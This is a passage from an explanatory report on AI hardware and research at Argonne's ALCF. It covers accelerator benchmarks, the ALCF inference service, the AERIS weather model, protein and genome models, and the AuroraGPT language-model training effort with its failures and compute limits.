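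Some of the A100 figures also conflict. In a separate test of sequence length, the study reports that four A100s trained the same model at 134,144 tokens per second. That would require 97 percent of their peak performance, which is hardly possible.

A second test used GenSLM, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on virus genomes. Eight A100s processed 1,150 tokens per second, eight SN30s 6,561, and a single CS-2 21,811. By 2025 Emani and Sastry were reporting 9,795 for the SN30s and 29,061 for the CS-2, which used only 40 percent of its wafer. The A100 figure was still 1,150, less than 4 percent of the chips' peak performance. They also reported that the SN30s did 5.6 times as much work per unit of energy as the A100s, and the CS-2 6.5 times as much.

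Memory is probably part of the reason. Training a model this size takes around 200 GB, not counting the data being processed, and eight of these A100s together have 320 GB. The eight B200 GPUs in each node of Minerva, the ALCF's newer Nvidia system, have 1,440 GB. Much of the lead might disappear on current GPUs, but Argonne would have to rerun the test to find out.

Memory capacity did bring one clear benefit at the time, which was training on longer sequences. A single SN30 could train a 13-billion-parameter model on sequences of 65,536 tokens, and a single CS-2 could handle 51,200. Training a much smaller model on sequences of one or two thousand tokens took four A100s. This matters for genomes, which are very long. However, the CS-2 slowed from 20,685 tokens per second on short sequences to 5,120 on the longest.

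The CS-2 can also skip weights that researchers have set to zero. When 90 percent of the weights were zero, a 30-billion-parameter model trained 3.8 times as fast. But in a related test, the same proportion of zeros made the model about 15 percent worse by the study's measure.

### Tests of generating text

For *LLM-Inference-Bench* (2024), Chitty-Venkata, Raskar and colleagues ran open language models on eight SambaNova SN40L chips, four Nvidia A100 GPUs and four H100s, the next generation. On Llama-3-8B, the SN40Ls processed the most tokens per second for batches of up to 32 requests. They took longer than the GPUs to produce the first token but produced the rest faster. The test used twice as many SN40Ls as GPUs of either type, and the H100 is no longer current.

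Gaudi2 outperformed the A100 in the same study, but ran out of memory on large batches. The study also shows that the A100 quickly became outdated as a baseline. With 64 simultaneous requests, H100s ran Llama-3-70B 7.8 times as fast as A100s. This is an extreme case because the A100s were short of memory, but the gap is larger than the per-chip lead of any accelerator except Cerebras's in the GPT-2 test.

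Usami and colleagues compared all 72 of the ALCF's Groq chips with one A100. They timed reading the prompt and writing the answer separately, because a GPU can process all of a prompt's tokens in parallel but has to write an answer one token at a time. The Groq system wrote a token every 3 milliseconds, about four times as fast as the A100. But the Groq system was up to 39 times slower at reading the prompt, because the program Groq supplied takes in one token at a time. With a prompt and an answer of 1,600 tokens each, the Groq system would finish in about 9 seconds and the A100 in about 22.

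Groq was therefore better for a single user who wanted a fast response, but much worse for a busy service, because it could handle only one request at a time. The A100 had a higher total output once it was handling more than four requests at once. With 32 short requests, the A100 generated 2,144 tokens per second, while the 72 Groq chips generated at most 336.

Even for a single user, Groq's chips would probably not be faster than a current GPU. A GPU's writing speed depends mostly on its memory speed, and Nvidia's B200 reads about 8 terabytes per second, five times as much as this A100. If the B200 fell short of its theoretical limit by as much as the A100 did, it would write a token in 2.4 to 2.7 milliseconds. At their combined rated speed, Groq's chips could read all the weights from memory in a few millionths of a second, so memory speed doesn't limit them. The time probably goes to moving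 data between the 72 chips and picking each token on the CPU.

Usami and colleagues also estimated how a system would perform if a GPU processed the prompt and Groq hardware generated the answer. Even over an ordinary 25-gigabit network, the pair would outperform an A100 alone unless the prompt was roughly 50 times as long as the answer. The testbed exists to explore combinations like this, but this one remains a calculation because there is no standard way to transfer a partly processed request from a GPU to another kind of chip.

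### A simulation on an AI chip

The accelerators' best result comes from nuclear physics. Tramm, Allen and colleagues used the CS-2's wafer for part of a program that follows individual neutrons through a reactor (*Efficient Algorithms for Monte Carlo Particle Transport on AI Accelerator Hardware*, 2023). At each step, the program looks up how likely a neutron of a given energy is to interact with each of 250 kinds of atomic nucleus in the fuel. These lookups are scattered across memory, so a GPU spends most of its time waiting for data.

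The data take up 60 megabytes, over a thousand times what one core can hold, so the team spread them over the grid. Neutrons first move up or down a column to reach the row that holds data for their energy. They then travel along the row, collecting information about a few nuclei at each core. The team also replaced a slow division with a random choice that gives the same result on average, using the random-number hardware Cerebras built in for AI training.

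The wafer did 8.36 billion lookups per second, 130 times as many as an A100 (64.3 million). The baseline was good this time because the team had more than doubled the GPU's speed by sorting the neutrons first. The wafer has 48 times as many transistors and draws 57 times as much power, so it did about 2.3 times as much work per watt. A newer GPU could well close that gap.

A newer GPU would be less likely to match the wafer on small problems. The CS-2 processed 744,000 neutrons in 280 microseconds, while the A100 took 368 microseconds to process just one. Adding more GPUs can't bring the time below 368 microseconds, because each GPU would still have to process at least one neutron.

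The team ported only the lookup step, using made-up data, one material and one temperature. In one GPU program, lookups take 67 percent of the running time. Even if lookups took no time, such a program would run only about three times as fast, so a larger speedup depends on moving the rest of it to the wafer too.

### What the chips cost their users

Getting a program to run is often the hard part. Emani and Sastry list porting effort, long compile times, gaps in the supported AI software and a shortage of debugging tools. In X-ray imaging, the SN30's memory let Argonne researchers process three-dimensional images of 256 points on each side at full resolution instead of having to shrink them. But they ran into poor support for Fourier transforms, which this kind of imaging relies on, and for image-processing operations in general.

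Small memories also cause problems. Llama2-7B in 16-bit numbers is nearly the largest model that fits on the ALCF's whole Groq system, and it leaves no room for a second full-length request. A Groq program also works only for the batch size it was compiled for. On the Cerebras wafer, Tramm and colleagues had to plan by hand how every message would move between neighbouring cores.

None of these studies compares prices. "Performance/$ is interesting too!", Emani remarks on a slide.

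### What happened to the vendors

SoftBank bought Graphcore in 2024. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, though Groq stayed in business. Intel, which had bought Habana in 2019, decided in early 2025 not to sell Falcon Shores, its planned GPU with Gaudi technology. Cerebras and SambaNova have kept supplying the ALCF with new hardware, but the ALCF uses its newer SambaNova system only to run models, not to train them.

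How much this hurts users depends on how they wrote their code. A model in PyTorch, the standard AI programming library, can move back to GPUs with modest changes, but most code written directly for a chip can't. Cerebras's low-level language, CSL, still works on the CS-3, so work like Tramm's can continue as long as Cerebras does. Groq's users are at greater risk. Groq supplied the Llama2-7B program that Usami and colleagues tested in compiled form, and someone would have to write and compile a new version to fix its slow processing of prompts.

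### The inference service

Users of Metis avoid most of these problems because they never program the chip. They use the ALCF Inference Service to send text to a model that is already running and get text back. *ALCF launches first large-scale AI inference service for open science* (Collins, 2026) reports that the facility deployed the service in 2025 and launched it publicly in May 2026. The service accepts requests in the same formats as OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial services, so existing programs need little more than a new address. ALCF argues that its service is also better for reproducible research, because companies can change their models without notice.

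A user first logs in through Globus, a service that lets researchers use their home institution's account elsewhere. The ALCF's gateway then checks the request and passes it to a cluster. Requests for Metis go there directly. Requests for Sophia, a cluster of 80 A100s, go through Globus Compute, which starts programs on remote machines. Globus Compute runs in Amazon's cloud, according to *FIRST* (2025), the paper on the software behind the ALCF's service. ALCF (2025) told users in a webinar that in December 2025 Metis offered only two chat models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and kept both loaded at all times.

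Anyone with an Argonne or ALCF account can log in. Users at 12 Department of Energy laboratories can too, through Genesis Mission projects, according to Globus' *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne*. By an undated count, the service had handled 13.5 million requests from 386 people and generated 15.9 billion tokens since an early version opened in July 2024. That is fairly modest, because one A100 running Llama2-7B at the best rate Usami and colleagues measured could generate as many tokens in about 86 days, though many of the service's models are far larger. The count combines two clusters, so Metis's share is unclear.

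One of the heavier uses was an evaluation of 15 models with more than 50,000 requests. ALCF says it took about 40 percent less time than if the researchers had set up each model themselves.

Most of the service's future capacity will come from GPUs. Salim (2026), in *ALCF Inference Service*, lists 96 SambaNova chips in Metis, 80 A100s in Sophia, 64 B200s in Minerva and 2,688 Nvidia GH200s in a new machine called Tara. Salim describes how requests reach Metis, Sophia and Minerva, but not Tara, which may not have been connected yet. Once Tara is connected, Metis will have about 3 percent of the service's chips.

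## What AI research have Polaris and Aurora made possible?

Researchers have used Polaris and Aurora to train AI models for weather, proteins, genomes and battery materials. The strongest scientific result is probably AERIS, a weather model that matched or beat a leading conventional forecasting system in tests on weather from 2020. The best-known project, a family of language models called AuroraGPT, is far behind its original plan. Its backers spoke in 2023 of models with up to a trillion parameters, but the largest one known to be finished has about 7 billion.

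### Running PyTorch without CUDA

Much PyTorch code is written for Nvidia GPUs, but on Aurora, PyTorch uses Intel's libraries in place of Nvidia's CUDA. Allen and colleagues describe PyTorch on Aurora as fully supported, though researchers still have to change any line that names CUDA directly. *Porting a Climate Emulator to Aurora* gives an example of a program that checks which kind of GPU and communication library the machine has before choosing which to use.

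Software for training large language models took longer to arrive. When AuroraGPT began, Megatron-DeepSpeed was the only framework that could train them at scale on Intel GPUs, according to *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026). By early 2026 a newer framework, torchtitan, had caught up, and the AuroraGPT team switched to it. The team keeps its own version of torchtitan for Intel hardware, and had to update it to match the original 46 times in seven weeks.

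Training also depends on communication between GPUs. Each GPU calculates how the model's weights should change to fit its own share of the examples, and all the GPUs must average these changes before the next step. Intel's oneCCL library does the averaging, using direct links between GPUs inside a node and the Slingshot network between nodes.

Even starting a job is hard at this scale. Loading PyTorch opens thousands of small files, and in a job on 4,096 nodes, about 50,000 processes request them at once. This overwhelms the servers that track file locations. A tool called Copper lets nodes share copies of files instead of each fetching its own, which cuts loading times by up to 90 percent, often to less than a minute. The AuroraGPT team instead copies its whole Python installation to every node before starting a job. Each node that has a copy passes it on to others, so reaching 4,096 nodes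 took 12.5 minutes, only about 11 times as long as reaching eight.

### Keeping a run alive

A training job usually stops if any one of its nodes fails. Sam Foreman, who helps lead AuroraGPT's training, uses the rule of thumb that a node fails about once a year (Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*). At that rate, a job on 10,000 nodes would fail about 27 times a day.

Teams therefore save checkpoints, which contain the weights and everything else needed to resume. A checkpoint of AuroraGPT's 20-billion-parameter model is 232 gigabytes, and saving it halts training for about 24 seconds. If a save takes C seconds and failures are M seconds apart on average, a team that saves every T seconds loses a fraction C/T of its time to saving and about T/(2M) to work lost in crashes. The total loss is smallest when T = √(2CM), or 12 minutes if a failure happens every three hours.

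Saving checkpoints in the background reduces the pause in training to 5.4 seconds. But the first version crashed the job when it ran on 512 or more nodes, because checkpoint traffic competed with training traffic on the same network.

Some failures were harder to notice because PyTorch's link to oneCCL ignored the time limit that should have ended a stalled exchange, so a stuck job could sit idle until its reserved time ran out. The team wrote a watchdog program that kills a job if it prints nothing for a set period, then restarts it with a spare node. On 23 May 2026, a job froze after 37 steps with no error message. The watchdog killed it 30 minutes later, replaced one node without confirming that it was at fault, and restarted the job. It had reached step 296 when its reserved time ran out.

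The worst bug Foreman and colleagues describe froze some of a model's weights for 17,400 training steps without stopping the run. The team had stored the weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the next number above 1 is about 1.008. One group of weights started at exactly 1, so each step's update of about 0.00002 was lost to rounding. The model's other weights were much smaller, and bfloat16 has finer gaps between small numbers, so they kept updating and the training curve looked normal. The problem showed up only in a separate test of school science questions, where the model's score stayed near chance. After the team switched to storing the weights in 32 bits, the 20-billion-parameter model's score on that test rose from 27 to 44 percent within 800 steps.

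### Genomes and proteins

GenSLMs, from 2022, is a set of language models that process genetic code instead of words. The team trained them on Polaris and Cerebras hardware, among other systems, first on genes from bacteria and similar organisms and then on genomes of the virus that causes Covid-19. They wanted to identify dangerous new variants quickly. The models could tell known variants apart, which is easier than predicting which variant will spread next. Argonne has since used one of the models mainly to test the speed of the AI Testbed's chips.

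MProt-DPO, from 2024, designs proteins. DPO stands for direct preference optimisation, a method that companies also use to make chatbots more helpful. Training uses pairs of outputs, one better than the other, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In MProt-DPO the outputs are protein sequences, and results from experiments or simulations determine which is better. Laboratory measurements can therefore guide the model without anyone having to write a formula for a good protein.

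The MProt-DPO paper claims a speed record in its title, "Breaking the ExaFLOPS Barrier". Foreman (2025), in *AuroraGPT*, shows a 3.5-billion-parameter version running on about 38,400 GPUs. That figure probably counts each half of a GPU separately, which would mean the model ran on 3,200 of Aurora's nodes. The scientific evidence is more modest, since the team tested the method on existing measurements of a yeast protein and on simulations of an enzyme. They had not yet shown how well new designs would work in the laboratory.

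More recently, Argonne researchers used Aurora to screen 50 billion small molecules for possible cancer drugs in about 20 minutes, according to ALCF (2025). That is more than 40 million molecules per second. The screening produces a list of candidates, and its value depends on how many of them work when chemists make and test them.

### AERIS and the weather

AERIS is a diffusion model, the kind of AI best known for generating pictures. It starts with random noise and removes the noise in ten steps, guided by the current weather, to estimate how the weather will change over the next 6 or 24 hours. It adds that change to the current weather and repeats the process for the following period. Different starting noise gives a different forecast, so 50 forecasts show a range of possible outcomes.

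Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues (2025) trained the AERIS weather model on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2018, with a grid point about every 30 kilometres, and tested it on 2020. Over 14 days, it matched or beat the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' ensemble, one of the best conventional forecasting systems. It was also competitive with GenCast, Google DeepMind's diffusion model. In one case study, AERIS correctly predicted five days ahead where Hurricane Laura would make landfall in Louisiana.

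The team also ran AERIS out to 90 days, and the simulated weather stayed realistic, whereas GenCast becomes unstable after about two weeks at this resolution. Realistic forecasts can still be wrong, though, and the evidence for accuracy at that range is mostly a good forecast of sea temperatures in one part of the Pacific in a single year. The paper says AERIS did as well as conventional seasonal systems worldwide, but it doesn't show the results.

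AERIS's 50 forecasts also resemble one another more than they should, so their spread understates the real uncertainty. The model does not use physical equations, so it can produce physically impossible weather. A forecasting centre would have to retrain it on live data before using it.

A model with 1.3 billion parameters produced all of these forecasts. In scaling tests, it reached 1.1 exaflops on 1,920 nodes. A 40-billion-parameter version set the speed record, sustaining 10.21 exaflops in mostly 16-bit arithmetic on 10,080 nodes, close to Aurora's HPL-MxP score. ALCF mentions the record speed and the 90-day forecasts in the same sentence, which could suggest that one model achieved both.

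The record still has practical value because the team reached it without needing a separate training example for each GPU. Using more GPUs usually means processing more examples per step, but beyond a certain batch size, extra examples barely help and training can become unstable. AERIS compares each point on the map only with others in the same window, a square of up to 60 by 60 points. This let the team spread the windows of one map over many nodes and keep 120,960 half-GPUs busy with only 1,960 maps per step.

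Fully training the larger versions would take a lot of computing time. Hatanpää and colleagues expect a 13-billion-parameter model to need about a week on an exascale machine, or 1.5 million node-hours, before it stops improving. At the record run's 50 maps per second, processing the 3 million maps used in training would take only about 17 hours, so larger models presumably need to train on many more maps.

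### AuroraGPT: the plan and the models

Intel's *Broad, Open HPC+AI Portfolio Powers Performance, Generative AI for Science* (2023) announced the project that became AuroraGPT. Argonne, Intel and HPE would use Aurora to build models "with as many as 1 trillion parameters", trained on general text, code, scientific papers and structured scientific data. The models would help design molecules and suggest experiments. Foster's *AuroraGPT* (2024) scheduled text models for 2023–24, followed by models that also handled other kinds of data, with the most advanced in 2025–26. The planned sizes were 7, 70, 200 and 1,000 billion parameters.

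The runs that Foreman listed in August 2026, together with the earlier 7-billion-parameter model, show how far the team had got:

| Parameters | Nodes | Training tokens | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 64 | 2 trillion | Finished |
| 2 billion, original software | 256 | 7.77 trillion | Finished |
| 2 billion, new software | 256 | 4.67 trillion | Finished |
| 20 billion | 512 | 605 billion | 13 percent done |
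| 20 billion, second run | 256 | 159 billion | 3 percent done |
| 80 billion | 512 | Almost none | Failed within 14 steps |

The 80-billion-parameter model failed with three different optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the weights after each step. Each time, the numbers overflowed almost at once. Foreman attributes the overflows to 16-bit arithmetic in very wide layers and reports a stable configuration with a slower start and a cap on the size of each change. One of the three failures used about 6,100 node-hours.

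The 20-billion-parameter model is more promising. After an eighth of its planned training, it predicted text better than the 2-billion-parameter model that had finished training on the new software.

The finished models' training data also differed from the plan. The longest run used public collections of text, mathematics and code from the Allen Institute for AI and Nvidia. These include some scientific writing, but Argonne had intended to distinguish AuroraGPT by using its own corpus. Thakur (2025), in *AuroraGPT*, describes plans to use about 100 million scientific papers, plus databases rewritten as prose so that a language model can read them.

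Argonne has made some of the models available. In September 2025 the ALCF's inference service offered four versions of AuroraGPT, alongside much larger models from OpenAI, Meta and others. An undated Argonne model card for one version, tuned to follow instructions, lists 5.93 billion parameters and 26 downloads in the previous month. There is little public evidence of how useful the AuroraGPT models are for research. Foreman and colleagues tracked training with four general tests of common sense and school science.

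ALCF's *AuroraGPT* calls the project a pilot to develop methods that other scientists can use, and it has done better at that than at building a product. The team cut the time needed to index 2 trillion tokens of training data from an hour to two minutes, and its start-up and recovery tools are open to anyone. But the same page describes plans for models of 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more, and the team has not reached even the bottom of that range.

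Some other groups have avoided the problem by starting from existing models. Researchers at the University of Cambridge used ALCF machines to turn papers on materials into questions and answers, then used these to fine-tune small existing language models. ALCF reports that the tuned models matched or beat larger general-purpose models on questions about materials, using a fraction of the computing power.

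### Testing models as research assistants

An AuroraGPT group also evaluates AI models, including those from other organisations. Its method, EAIRA, combines multiple-choice questions, open-ended problems, complete research tasks and observation of scientists at work. For astronomy, the researchers had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write 4,425 questions from 885 review articles, and people checked 200 of them. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in 2024, but by September 2025 Thakur thought the test was probably too easy to distinguish between the best models.

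The largest exercise was an "AI Jam" in February 2025, when about 1,500 scientists at nine national laboratories tried commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic on their own research problems. They submitted more than 2,800 problems and assessed more than 15,000 responses. The event did not test any models trained on Aurora.

Work on safety is less well documented. Thakur names three benchmarks that the group planned to use but gives no results from them. One is WMDP, which tests for knowledge that could help someone make weapons.

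### What a month of the whole machine would buy

At ten exaflops, or 10^19 operations per second, Aurora would perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in a 30-day month (2.59 million seconds). AERIS shows that Aurora can train a neural network at this speed, at least for a short time. The figure includes time spent loading data and communicating, but not time lost to breakdowns over a month.

AuroraGPT's longest run took about 9 × 10^22 operations, assuming six operations per parameter for each token. A month of the full machine could supply 280 times as many, enough to train a 400-billion-parameter model on nearly 11 trillion tokens. The trillion-parameter model announced in 2023 would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, or more than four and a half months, if it were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb. A design that uses only some of its parameters for each token would need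 fewer operations.

Commercial developers have gone well beyond this. Meta trained Llama 3 405B in 2024 on about 16,000 Nvidia H100s, and Foreman cites a 54-day stretch of that training. If the GPUs averaged 40 percent of their peak, those 54 days alone came to about 3 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than Aurora's hypothetical month. Outside estimates of the training compute for the largest models of 2025 exceed 10^26 operations, which would take Aurora at least about four months.

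The ALCF is unlikely to give one project even a month on 10,080 of Aurora's nodes. That would take 7.3 million node-hours, a quarter of what Aurora's 34 INCITE projects received in total in 2025, and would shut out dozens of other projects while it ran. Those 34 projects received less than 0.9 million node-hours each on average, so even the week that the AERIS team wants for its next model is well above a normal grant.

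Language models would be better served by a smaller share of the machine for longer, but INCITE's 2,000-node threshold encourages projects to use more nodes for less time. Foreman and colleagues argue that training a language model on that many nodes tends to require very large batches, which make training unstable and the model worse. AuroraGPT's main runs have used 256 or 512 nodes, less than 5 percent of Aurora. Techniques like the one in AERIS can reduce this conflict by splitting each example over more GPUs, but they require more work and more communication.

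### How much of the work is AI

The ALCF doesn't publish how much machine time goes to AI. Its early science programme, which prepared 19 projects for Aurora, gave equal weight to simulation, data analysis and machine learning. The best available guide to the first year is the list of 11 projects in the facility's review of 2025. Five are mainly about AI, two combine AI with large simulations, and four are mostly conventional calculation or modelling. The list covers all the ALCF's machines, and the facility chose the projects to promote its work. AI's share of Aurora's time could easily be smaller than the list suggests, particularly as physics received 40 percent of the INCITE hours.

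Some of the biggest calculations use no AI. In 2025 Argonne cosmologists ran two simulations of the universe from identical starting conditions, one with constant dark energy and one in which it changes over time. They released the data so others could look for signs of the difference in telescope surveys.

Aurora's design may help most with projects that combine simulation and AI. A team led by the University of Southern California simulated how light affects a material with more than a trillion atoms, at 1.87 exaflops. It used an AI model to predict how the atoms behave, which takes much less computation than solving the quantum equations for all of them. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder are simulating the airflow around an aircraft's tail in great detail and using the results to train a model of small-scale turbulence, so that later simulations can leave out much of the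 detail.
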